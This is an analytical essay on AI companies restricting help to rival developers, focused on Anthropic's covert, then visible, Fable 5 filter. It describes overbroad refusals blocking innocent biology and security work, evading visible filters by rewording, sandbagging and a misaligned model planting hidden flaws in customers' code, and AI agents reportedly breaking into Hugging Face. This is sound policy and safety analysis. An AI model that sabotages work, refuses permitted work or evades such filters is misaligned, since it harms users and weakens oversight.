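Amodei went further in September, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators that access. Amodei was not asking for a halt, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, calls a pause infeasible and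 undesirable. It does propose legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the September proposal, but the American and Chinese governments did not. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Trump rejected it on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei had combined the proposal with a request that Washington stop selling powerful chips to China, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry then dismissed it in those terms. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sides with Trump. ChinaTalk's analysis gives some reason to doubt his objection, because Chinese companies that learn from American models would slow down too.

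Other critics think the problem lies with Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the company winning it set the pace. Amodei concedes in his November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he accepts this because he thinks a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a faster race, which is not worth it if Anthropic's own safety standards are still far too low.

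The July statement doesn't mention help to outside developers. Amodei's September essay covers one form of it, unauthorised distillation. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he asked policymakers to prevent companies in authoritarian countries from doing this, and to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". That request doesn't cover a paying customer who uses Claude to write training code, or a careless developer in a democracy.

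But such help would matter more if the leading companies did agree to slow down. A company outside the agreement could use the leaders' models to catch up while the leaders held back, as the follower does in the pause example. Anthropic warned in June that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". Companies that agreed to slow down would therefore also have to agree on what outsiders may use their models for.

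## How developers restrict such help now

The leading AI companies haven't agreed on what outsiders may use their models for, so each sets its own rules. Most of these rules are in contracts, which forbid customers from building competing models. In June 2026 Anthropic went further and limited the help Fable 5 gives with frontier development, at first without telling users.

### Contracts and cut-off access

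Anthropic's consumer terms forbid people to use Claude to develop competing products, and this includes using it "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read literally, this might cover a student who trains a small spam filter with Claude's help. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use barred customers from using its models' output to develop models that compete with its own. Google had a similar ban in its terms for the Gemini API, the service through which programmers use its models.

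A ban on using a model's output applies most clearly to distillation, where the teacher's answers become the student's training data. It can also cover engineering help, because the training code a model writes is output. But engineering help is harder to prove, because a model whose training code Claude wrote wouldn't be expected to call itself Claude, as a model distilled from Claude sometimes does.

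Suppliers find it much easier to cut off a company they can identify. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced access for Windsurf, a maker of coding software, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. That August, Wired reported, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude because OpenAI's staff had used Claude's coding tool. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety tests. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end access for Cursor, another maker of coding software, after SpaceX, owner of the competing Grok models, bought the company. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

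Competition or ownership prompted each of these decisions. None of them depended on how well the customer protected its own models, which is the concern behind premise 2. A supplier acting on that premise might sell to a careful rival and turn away a careless start-up that posed no commercial threat.

Cut-offs also do little against a company that hides its identity, as Anthropic says the distillers did with fraudulent accounts. This is one reason to filter requests as well as accounts. Anthropic argues in the Fable 5 system card that a filter also holds back developers willing to ignore the terms.

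### What the safety frameworks measure

Large AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would call for stronger protections. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets a threshold for automated research. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress reaches double the expected rate, automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely.

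If the supply of chips grows at its usual pace, doubling the overall rate of progress requires methods to improve more than twice as fast. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and training methods that are three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two years of such progress in one would bring a gain of 81 times. If the supply of chips still only triples, better methods have to provide the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of ordinary progress in methods (3 × 3 × 3). On these numbers, Anthropic's threshold matches the tripled pace of software progress that Forethought treats as very dangerous.

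Anthropic applies both tests to itself. When it assessed Mythos 5, it considered whether the model could stand in for its researchers and whether Anthropic's own progress had sped up, and it concluded that the model fell short. Its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons instead depend on what the model would let an outsider do.

A model can therefore help customers a great deal before it meets the research threshold. With Kwa's exponent for labour, even a model that tripled researchers' productivity would not double a company's pace. METR (2026) thought the February risk report had overlooked such speed-ups.

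Anthropic's planned response to crossing the threshold also concerns its own operations. The company would log all critical development work and have AI analyse the logs, systematically test its models' alignment, and pursue ambitious security research. Its recommendations for the whole industry come closer to covering customers, because Anthropic thinks a frontier developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the developer's products or stealing its weights.

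That could include a receiving developer who uses Claude to build a dangerous model. But the protections Anthropic lists, such as resistance to jailbreaks and theft, suggest it was thinking of someone who misuses the supplier's model directly. Anthropic also says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's risk assessments cover one danger to outside developers, that Claude might deliberately sabotage their research (Pathway 7). The danger that Claude does good research for a rival with poor safeguards appears only among the February report's caveats.

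OpenAI and Google DeepMind also defined their 2025 thresholds largely in terms of their own research. OpenAI's first threshold was a model that helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Its main response was better security. Google DeepMind came closer to the present concern, warning that misuse of a model able to speed up AI progress could let others acquire or spread powerful models unsafely. But its threshold for automation was a model that could do the work of any AI research team at Google.

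The Fable 5 restriction therefore went beyond what Anthropic's framework required. thezvi takes AI companies' frameworks seriously but not literally, and expects a company to treat an obviously risky model that falls just short of a threshold as though it had crossed it. This lets a company act early, but leaves outsiders with no stated test for when the restriction should start, which later models it should cover, or when it should end. Anthropic's policy allows for a remedy, since it says that earlier thresholds with milder protections may be sensible.

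### The first version of the Fable 5 restriction

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the launch post, it described filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised to tell users whenever one of these filters passed their request to a weaker model. The post didn't mention frontier development. The restriction on helping with that appeared only in the 319-page system card.

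The original passage, which Willison preserved, covered requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development", including work on pretraining pipelines and chip design. Anthropic wrote that users would not see these safeguards at work and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. It would keep answering, but less effectively. This is *covert degradation*, in which the supplier weakens a model's answers without telling the user.

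Anthropic named three methods for weakening a model's answers. *Prompt modification* changes the request before the model processes it, such as by adding an instruction to keep the answer general. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that engineers add to the model's internal calculations while it writes, to make some kinds of answer more likely. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small set of weights that changes how the model behaves, and a company could switch these on for flagged requests. Anthropic didn't specify in that passage how much weaker the answers would become.

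Weakening a model by the right amount is hard. Anthropic later disclosed that early prototypes of its restriction had caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase apparent distress. Failures this obvious would also alert users, so a covert limit has to leave the answers looking normal.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The affected share of those organisations' own requests would have been much higher. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and accounted for all the flagged requests, Fable 5 would have weakened about 30% of its answers to them. But companies that build AI probably use Claude more than most customers do, and if the affected ones sent 3% of all traffic, the share would have been 1%.

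Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Willison was "not at all keen" on a model that silently corrupted its replies, and he found the justification rather like science fiction. Goldman quotes Lambert, who called it "appalling" to secretly lose access to the best models for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the "secret sabotage" policy gave support to people who call AI safety a cover for monopoly.

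Others would have objected even if users had known about the filter. Behnam Neyshabur, who once helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, imagined Fable helping someone work on Alzheimer's disease and then "becoming a bit dumb" at the part that involved AI. He thinks concentrating these capabilities slows science and is bad for humanity overall.

### The reversal

Within two days, Anthropic told Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. Willison (2026) reproduces its longer explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. A visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it to find its limits, so it has to be robust. Anthropic thought it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release Fable 5 quickly with very few false alarms.

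The company revised the system card on 11 June.

| | Card of 9 June | Card of 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a flagged request | A weakened answer from Fable 5 | An answer from Opus 4.8, or a refusal |
| Notice to the user | None | Every time |
| Expected reach | About 0.03% of traffic | No figure, though Anthropic expected more false alarms |

The fallback to Opus 4.8 for flagged requests came only with the revision. The original text explicitly ruled it out, though some press reports have said the first version had it too.

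How a flagged request is handled now depends on how the customer reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus answers the request and the user gets a notice. Programmers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's main programming interface get a refusal with a category that explains it, unless they have arranged for another model to take over. If an agent is working overnight, the software can then record which step failed and why.

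A flagged user gets the fallback model, Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5, and loses the difference in capability. On SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real software tasks, Anthropic reports 80% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8. On the Diamond part of FrontierCode, another programming test, the scores were 29.3 and 13.4. Neither test measures skill at training frontier models, but the second gap suggests that the loss can be large on difficult work. The restriction removes only part of the uplift, because the user still has a capable assistant.

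Anthropic apologised for hiding the limit but kept it. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop these refusals entirely. The suspension of Fable 5 on 12 June had a separate cause.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

The card cites Section 6.1 of Anthropic's February risk report to justify the restriction. That section supports the general worry about developers without commensurate safeguards, but it doesn't mention customers who use Claude to write training code or show that engineering help contributes much to the danger.

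To complete its argument, Anthropic would need to explain what had changed since February. The original card began to do so by citing the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development. The revision made the restriction more honest towards users but its basis less clear, because the revised section on the restriction omits that phrase. Anthropic instead says there that it is concerned about speeding up AI development overall and remains uncertain how severe the risks are.

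Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic calls the measures "competitive use safeguards". The name alone doesn't show that the motive was commercial, and a company can have more than one reason for a rule. But if the aim were to keep help from developers without commensurate safeguards, a rival that could prove it had them should get an exemption, whereas a rule against competitors would refuse every rival.

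Anthropic already lets vetted biology users with beneficial projects apply for abilities that Fable 5 withholds. The card describes no such programme for AI developers. The filter checks requests for frontier development, regardless of how good the developer's safeguards are. This fits the competition label better than the safety argument. Anthropic could reply that judging another company's safeguards is much harder than vetting a biologist, and that few frontier developers would let a competitor inspect them. An independent body might be able to judge them, though. Until someone offers exemptions, the filter will also catch developers to whom premise 2 doesn't apply.

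### Whether covert degradation was dishonest

A person who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to write code for a new way of dividing a training run among 500 chips. The filter flags the request, and the model writes code that works but runs slowly. The researcher concludes that the idea is poor and gives it up, although the fault was in the code. She has lost time and money, and may tell colleagues that the method doesn't work.

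This is deceptive even if every sentence in the answer is true, because the supplier has led her to believe she is getting the model's best effort. A warning in the system card that Fable 5 weakens some answers doesn't fix the problem, because she still can't tell whether it weakened hers.

The warning also gives other users a reason to suspect that ordinary mistakes come from deliberate weakening. Suppose that 5% of Fable 5's answers about AI development would be poor even without weakening, and that every weakened answer is poor. The table uses the three rates from Anthropic's traffic estimate and the two worked cases above.

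| Share of a user's requests that the filter weakens | Share of the user's poor answers that are deliberate |
|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 30% | 90% |

An average customer who suspected the filter would nearly always be wrong and a heavily affected one would nearly always be right, but customers wouldn't know which kind they were. They also couldn't report false alarms, so Anthropic would have had trouble finding and fixing them.

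Covert degradation also conflicts with Anthropic's defences against misaligned models. The company tests for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. For Pathway 7, it relies partly on customers to notice a sabotaging model's "clumsy or inexplicable actions". But a customer who knew about the covert filter could easily blame it for a strange failure and not investigate further. That would make real sabotage harder to detect at the companies where Anthropic considers it most dangerous.

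A serious argument in Anthropic's defence is that a visible filter is easier to evade. Someone who wants forbidden help can reword a request until the warning disappears, and can use software to automate the search. If the filter is covert, they must judge whether each answer is as good as it could be, which is slow and uncertain, especially if they have never seen Fable 5's full ability on the task. A developer with a visible filter may therefore need to block a wider range of requests, including more innocent ones.

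Suppose a covert filter catches 3 requests in 10,000 and a visible one has to catch 30 to work equally well. Making the filter visible would then deny Fable 5's help to 27 more requests in 10,000 so that the users behind the other 3 know they are being restricted. A defender of the covert filter can add that Anthropic disclosed the practice in advance, and that customers who break its terms have a weak claim to its best work. Banks also keep their fraud rules secret, since criminals would learn from them.

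But these arguments don't justify misleading the customers whom the filter catches by mistake, because those customers have broken no terms. A bank that suspects fraud might not explain why it stopped a payment, but it doesn't pretend that the payment went through. The 27 extra requests in the example are also a smaller harm than they appear, because Opus 4.8 answers them and the users know it did. But an innocent researcher among the original 3 could waste weeks on a result that she had no reason to doubt.

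The defence is also hard to square with Anthropic's other filters, which were visible from the start even though people who want help with biological weapons or hacking have just as much reason to probe for gaps. Anthropic could answer that frontier development is especially hard to distinguish from ordinary AI research, so a wide visible filter would do more damage there. This is plausible and probably the strongest reason for treating the case differently. But the same difficulty would lead a covert filter to make mistakes, and those mistakes would stay hidden.

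A supplier might keep some of the advantage by waiting a day to tell users which answers the filter had weakened. An evader would get much slower feedback, while an honest researcher could redo the work before relying on it. The delay would still mislead people for a day, and a patient evader could still learn from the notices. This would deceive users less than Anthropic's first choice did, but an immediate notice is better still if the supplier can accept a wider filter.

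Anthropic also gave its models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 preferred the visible version, though it still expressed some concerns. Its preference adds little to the case against secrecy, since a model that Anthropic trained to value honesty would be expected to prefer openness.

### The rule since June

The revised June card remains Anthropic's clearest public account of the restriction. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and that model's system card lists biology and cybersecurity as examples of areas where the company blocks some tasks. The card's summary and introduction don't mention frontier development, and its table of contents lists no equivalent of the June section on new safeguards.

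This doesn't show that Anthropic has dropped the restriction. The company presents the two areas only as examples, and the launch post for Fable 5 also left out frontier development, even though the covert filter was already running. But a developer deciding whether to build on Fable 5.1 would want a clear answer. The card states that Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, and a similar sentence about frontier development would have been enough.

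The fallback may also have become more capable since June. Anthropic wrote that flagged requests in its apps would go to the most recent Opus model, then Opus 4.8, and it has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If it still does this, a flagged user of Fable 5 now gets more help than in June, unless the newer Opus models have a similar filter. The restriction would then keep rivals behind Anthropic's best public model without setting a fixed limit on the help they get. That could still make sense as a safety measure if other companies' models are improving at the same rate, because withholding help that is available elsewhere achieves little.

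Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI or Google does anything similar beyond enforcing its contracts. If a company covertly weakened answers and never disclosed it, customers would see only an occasional disappointing answer. Critics were able to object to Anthropic's covert filter because Anthropic had described it, though deep in a long document. A company that concluded only that disclosure causes trouble might keep its next filter secret.

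A supplier can also decline to sell a model at all, as Anthropic is doing with Model 2. thezvi suggests that Anthropic may have specialised it for internal tasks, or may consider it too dangerous to release, either because it could cause direct harm or because it would speed up other developers. If the last reason played a part, this is a much stricter version of the Fable 5 restriction, because outside developers get no help from the model while Anthropic keeps using it internally.

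## Whether restricting help would reduce the risk

Premise 4 is that restricting the help would lower the risk of catastrophe without unacceptable drawbacks. A developer that can't use Fable 5 for some task uses the next best model, which may be Claude Opus 4.8, a competitor's model or an open-weight model that the developer runs on its own chips. A restriction can therefore remove only the *counterfactual uplift*, the difference between the help the developer would have had and the help it can still get.

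### What the developer loses

In the earlier worked case, a model made 60% of a team's work five times as fast. With labour and compute equally important, twelve months' work then took about 8.7 months. If the supplier withholds that model and the best substitute makes the same tasks four times as fast, the team needs 0.40 + 0.60/4 = 0.55 of its original working time, up from 0.52. Twelve months' work then takes 12 × √0.55, or about 8.9 months, so the restriction delays the developer by about a week.

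The better model saves more than three months compared with having no AI. Using that figure to argue for a restriction would overstate the restriction's effect more than tenfold.

The loss is much larger if the substitute is poor, or if it can't do some of the tasks at all.

| What the best substitute can do | Twelve months' work takes | Loss from the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| All the tasks, four times as fast | 8.9 months | about a week |
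| All the tasks, twice as fast | 10.0 months | six weeks |
| Half the tasks, five times as fast | 10.5 months | nearly eight weeks |
| None of the tasks | 12.0 months | more than three months |

Even the last row assumes that people can do the work themselves at their old speed. Suppose a company owns thousands of unusual chips but employs nobody who can write fast kernels for them. If Fable is the only model that can write them and its help is restricted, the training run has to wait until another model can or the company hires an expert.

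It isn't clear which of these cases is typical. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic made its money from. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found K3 far behind the leading American models at turning flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Writing attacks is different from writing training code, but the result suggests that a substitute that is close on everyday work can still be far behind on the hardest tasks.

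Anthropic's restriction also covers only part of what an AI developer does. The help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists distributed training infrastructure, the design of AI chips, and kernels for certain non-standard chips. It also applies the restriction to Fable 5.1, which that model's system card had left unclear. Suppose these tasks make up 10% of a team's work, and Opus does them four times as fast as people would. Fable would do them five times as fast, as it still does for another 50% of the work. The team then loses little more than a day in a year's work. The restriction would matter only if Fable were much better than Opus at the listed tasks, or if those tasks delayed everything else. Either is possible, but Anthropic gives no figures.

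A short delay could still be worthwhile. In the earlier illustration of a careless release, four months of help added 0.12 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that would kill ten million people. By the same formula, a week of help would add about 0.007 points, or some 740 expected deaths, and preventing those would justify a good deal of inconvenience. But the value of a week's delay depends almost entirely on the yearly chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If that chance is 0.01% instead of 0.5%, a week of help would add only about 15 expected deaths.

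### How long a delay one company can buy

The worked case depends on invented speeds, but the gap between models gives a rough upper limit on the delay. Suppose the best substitute always trails the withheld model by six months. The developer then has tools as good as those it would otherwise have had six months earlier, so it could do what it would have done, six months later. The restriction can't delay it by more than that unless the gap grows, and the delay will usually be much shorter.

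Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the gap on its Capabilities Index had averaged four months since January. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared hacking ability. On short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the closed Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In long simulated attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months older than GLM-5.2. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

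Four months may be too low an estimate of the gap, even for general ability. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score on a test and an open-weight model doing the same. Across 17 tests, the current gap was about twice as long on tests with private questions as on public ones. One likely reason is that developers train on the public questions, or on similar ones. The private tests may exaggerate the gap a little, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a poor set-up can lower the scores.

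| What the estimate measures | Months behind |
|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch's index, May 2026 | 4 |
| Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Private tests | 8 to 10 |
| Hacking, AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Hacking, Epoch, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, and none of these tests measures help with frontier training. The estimates also give the age of the closed models that open-weight models have now matched, but a developer that has just lost access needs to know how long the next match will take. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. About four to ten months is a reasonable limit on the delay for a developer that has only open-weight models to fall back on.

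When a single company restricts its model, developers can still use its competitors' closed models. In Epoch's May figures, the best public models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about three points of one another, and the uncertainty in each score was larger than that. OpenAI gained about a point a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and at that pace three points is about three months of progress. A company that withholds the leading model can therefore delay a developer by perhaps three months at most, and a company whose model isn't the best may not delay it at all. Anthropic's lead may have been larger for a while after it released Fable 5 in June.

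Companies such as Moonshot and Zhipu, the receiving developers that best fit the careless-release threat model, are also the hardest to delay because they can use their own models. Those models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both always solved. A company could spend the difference on extra attempts, which would make up for some of the gap in ability.

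### If every leading company followed the rule

If all the leading companies refused this help, the best substitute would be an open-weight model. If that model made the tasks three times as fast, twelve months' work would take about 9.3 months. The developer would lose nearly three weeks, compared with a week if only one company refused. The upper limit on the delay would rise from about three months to between four and ten months.

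A common rule might also widen the gap over time. If it kept open-weight companies from distilling the leading models, their models would probably improve more slowly, and so would the tools of everyone who relies on them. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation is worth about six and a half months to Chinese companies, which suggests that this effect could be larger than the loss of engineering help.

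Such a rule would be hard to keep. Each company that joins makes staying out more profitable, because companies outside can sell to the customers it turns away. Open-weight developers have little reason to join and couldn't enforce the rule on models they have already published. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models so far doesn't cover open models.

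Anthropic could reply that some company has to go first. That is a fair defence of acting alone, but the benefit then depends on whether other companies follow, and outsiders can't tell whether any have.

Defenders also have to use the months gained. AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. This works fairly well for software, where defenders can find and repair flaws. A few extra months would do less against a biological weapon if countries needed years to build up vaccine stocks.

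### Why frontier development is hard to recognise

A filter has to classify a request from its text and whatever files the model reads. Software that divides a training run among 8 chips looks much like software that divides it among 8,000. The Olmo team needed such software for a model far behind the frontier, and a safety researcher who trains small models to study how deceptive behaviour develops may need it too. Companies that run models but don't train them also want fast kernels. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis complained in June that Fable was degrading its work on running models efficiently.

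A request for help leaves out most of what makes a developer dangerous under premise 2. Training code doesn't show how many chips the developer has, whether they will publish the weights, or how well they will test the finished model.

Biology is a little easier, because some subjects are dangerous whoever asks about them, but harmless and dangerous requests can still be hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic deals with such cases by adding a *safety margin*, which means blocking requests that are very likely innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

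Anthropic calls all its blocking safeguards for Fable "intentionally broad", including the one on frontier development. The classifiers also check search results, connected documents and the model's memory of earlier conversations, so people can trigger them with text they didn't write. For example, if a researcher asks Fable to summarise someone else's paper on distributed training, the request might be sent to Opus.

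### Wrong flags and right ones

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when its target is rare. Anthropic's first estimate, which Willison preserved, was that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in a million. If 300 requests in a million were in fact frontier development, a filter that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everything else would flag 270 requests correctly and about 1,000 wrongly.

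| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier development | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Everything else | about 1,000 | about 998,700 | 999,700 |

Only about 21% of the flags are correct, even though the filter classifies 99.9% of innocent requests correctly. For 90% of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only 30 of the million requests, a false-alarm rate of 0.003%.

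Anthropic says that as of September 2026 its false-positive rates are lowest for biology, distillation and frontier development. This is encouraging, but Anthropic gives no numbers, and even with a low rate, most flags could be wrong. To discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic also charges for requests in these categories that it blocks before Claude has written anything. It does not charge for such requests in other categories. A customer whose request the filter flags by mistake may therefore pay for both the refusal and the answer from Opus.

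The mistakes won't be spread evenly either. A novelist will hardly ever set off this filter. If all 1,000 wrong flags fell on the 10,000 innocent requests that look most like frontier development, the filter would flag one in ten of those. People who study how models learn could then run into false alarms every day, even if the rate is negligible for customers as a whole.

### What the filters have cost researchers

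The best-documented drawbacks of restricting help come from Anthropic's filters for biology and hacking. These filters cover different subjects from the restriction on frontier development, but they show what happens when a company starts with a broad filter and corrects it later.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Fable switched to Opus on the first turn of essentially every session started by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, even when he typed only "Hello". In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut fallbacks to Opus by about 85% in its tests. The company still doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology or drug development.

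After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The models' hacking safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team instead ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The company added that it wasn't arguing against safety measures on commercial models. The episode is evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders in an emergency, and that a capable user can quickly find a substitute.

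Restrictions can also keep evaluators from measuring what a model can do. Digital Applied (2026) notes that Anthropic reported no score for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, a programming test, because rebuilding a compiled program sets off the hacking filter. An outside evaluator with ordinary access would presumably have the same problem. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a newer hacking classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one.

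There is less evidence on how the restriction affects safety research. Some safety researchers hesitated to use Fable while the restriction was covert, but nobody has measured how much work they lost or how often the visible filter interrupts them now.

Anthropic defends its wide biology filter by pointing out that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it built a better filter. Compared with that delay, the release gave even a badly affected biologist Fable's help with other work and took away nothing they already had. The defence is weaker for frontier development, because Anthropic had already built a narrower filter for it, although that filter was covert.

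It's also hard to argue that the restriction would barely slow a rival but badly slow honest researchers. If a rival loses only a week by using Opus instead of Fable, an honest researcher doing the same tasks loses about a week too. If only Fable can do the work, both lose a great deal. In the base-rate example, the filter flags nearly four innocent requests for every one it flags correctly. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to speed up a careless developer than to slow down an honest one. Someone who takes the threat models seriously could accept that ratio. But the filter is nearly certain to slow honest researchers, and it reduces the risk only if a flagged developer would have built something dangerous.

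### Whom each kind of restriction stops and burdens

Besides filtering every request, a supplier can restrict help by checking who its customers are, giving special access to people it has vetted, or monitoring each account's activity over time.

| Restriction | Whom it stops | Whom it burdens |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on every request | Anyone whose request looks like frontier development | Academics and safety researchers who write similar code |
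| Identity checks | Companies that the supplier has banned | Everyone who opens an account |
| Vetted access | Everyone the supplier hasn't approved | Small groups and independent researchers, who find it harder to prove who they are |
| Account-level monitoring | Customers who do restricted work over a long period | All customers, through some loss of privacy |

A filter works even when the supplier doesn't know who is asking. Within days of Fable's release, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to use the model to speed up their own (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*). Later events partly support him, since Zhipu gave up trying to distil hacking skills from Fable. But Moonshot concentrated on Opus, and Alibaba kept using Claude on an enormous scale. The filter seems to have protected Fable better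 than it slowed these companies down.

Identity checks would have made it harder to open the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described in February. They address the question premise 2 raises, which is who is getting the help, and they don't interrupt an academic in the middle of a task. But they work badly where the supplier can't see the final user. The Next Web reports that unauthorised resellers offer Claude to Chinese developers for as little as a tenth of the list price. Verifying who owns an account also doesn't show how well the owner will protect a finished model.

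In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Nathan Lambert argues that Anthropic should have set up a programme to vet academics and non-profit workers and give them access without the safeguards. He treats the rest as a matter of knowing one's customers. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, vetted users in cybersecurity and biology can get access to Mythos 5.1. The company's help page mentions plans to open up more research in these two fields, but no plans for AI research.

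Such an exemption could make the filter much more accurate. If vetted researchers account for 80% of the 1,000 wrong flags, exempting them leaves 200, and the share of correct flags rises from 21% to 57%. A careless developer would benefit only if it passed the vetting. The programme would have to be open to small groups and people outside rich universities, or it would mainly help those who already have the most resources.

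Account-level monitoring improves accuracy by using more evidence. Months of work on a training run across thousands of chips are much stronger evidence than one request for training code. Suppose a second check of each flagged account's history confirms 90% of the correct flags but only 1% of the wrong ones. That leaves 243 correct flags and about 10 wrong ones, so 96% are right. Real results would probably be worse, because a university that trains its own models has an account history much like a company's, and the second check would often repeat the first one's mistakes. The account also continues to receive help while the evidence builds up.

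Monitoring also requires a supplier to keep and examine records of what its customers do. AI developers have particular reason to worry about this, since their supplier is often their competitor. Customers had already raised data retention with Anthropic before Fable 5.1, and the company now offers businesses a system that it says gives them complete privacy. A narrow filter with exemptions for vetted researchers would intrude less than monitoring every customer, and the supplier could then focus its monitoring on accounts that the filter flags repeatedly.

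## Whether a developer is morally responsible for what others build with its help

Premise 5 is that a developer ought to lower the risk of catastrophe if it can do so without giving up too much. The same duty would then fall on anyone else who could do this, including a bank or a power company. A supplying developer differs from them because its own model helps build the other model, and most people think it is worse to help with a wrong than to stand by while it happens.

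### Causing, contributing and failing to prevent

If a supplier's misaligned model plants a hidden flaw in a customer's training code and the new model later does harm because of it, the supplier has *caused* harm through a defective product. In the careless-release threat model, the supplier's model works well but the customer publishes something dangerous, so the supplier has *contributed* to a wrong that someone else committed. If the customer instead builds the same model with its own engineers, and the supplier knows but does nothing, the supplier has only *failed to prevent* the harm.

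A supplier that refuses to write training code for a reckless developer is declining to take part, which is much less than policing that developer. So someone who thinks private companies have no duty to stop others' wrongdoing can still think they have a duty not to help with it. This duty gives premise 5 a firmer basis, but the premise then covers fewer cases, because it applies only when the supplier would be contributing to a wrong.

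A developer that supplies a model to help build another could be complicit in the receiving developer's recklessness even if nobody dies. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done wrong by endangering other people, and so has a developer that publishes, without proportionate precautions, a model able to help with biological weapons. But if the receiving developer takes reasonable care and an accident happens anyway, there may be no wrong for the supplier to be complicit in.

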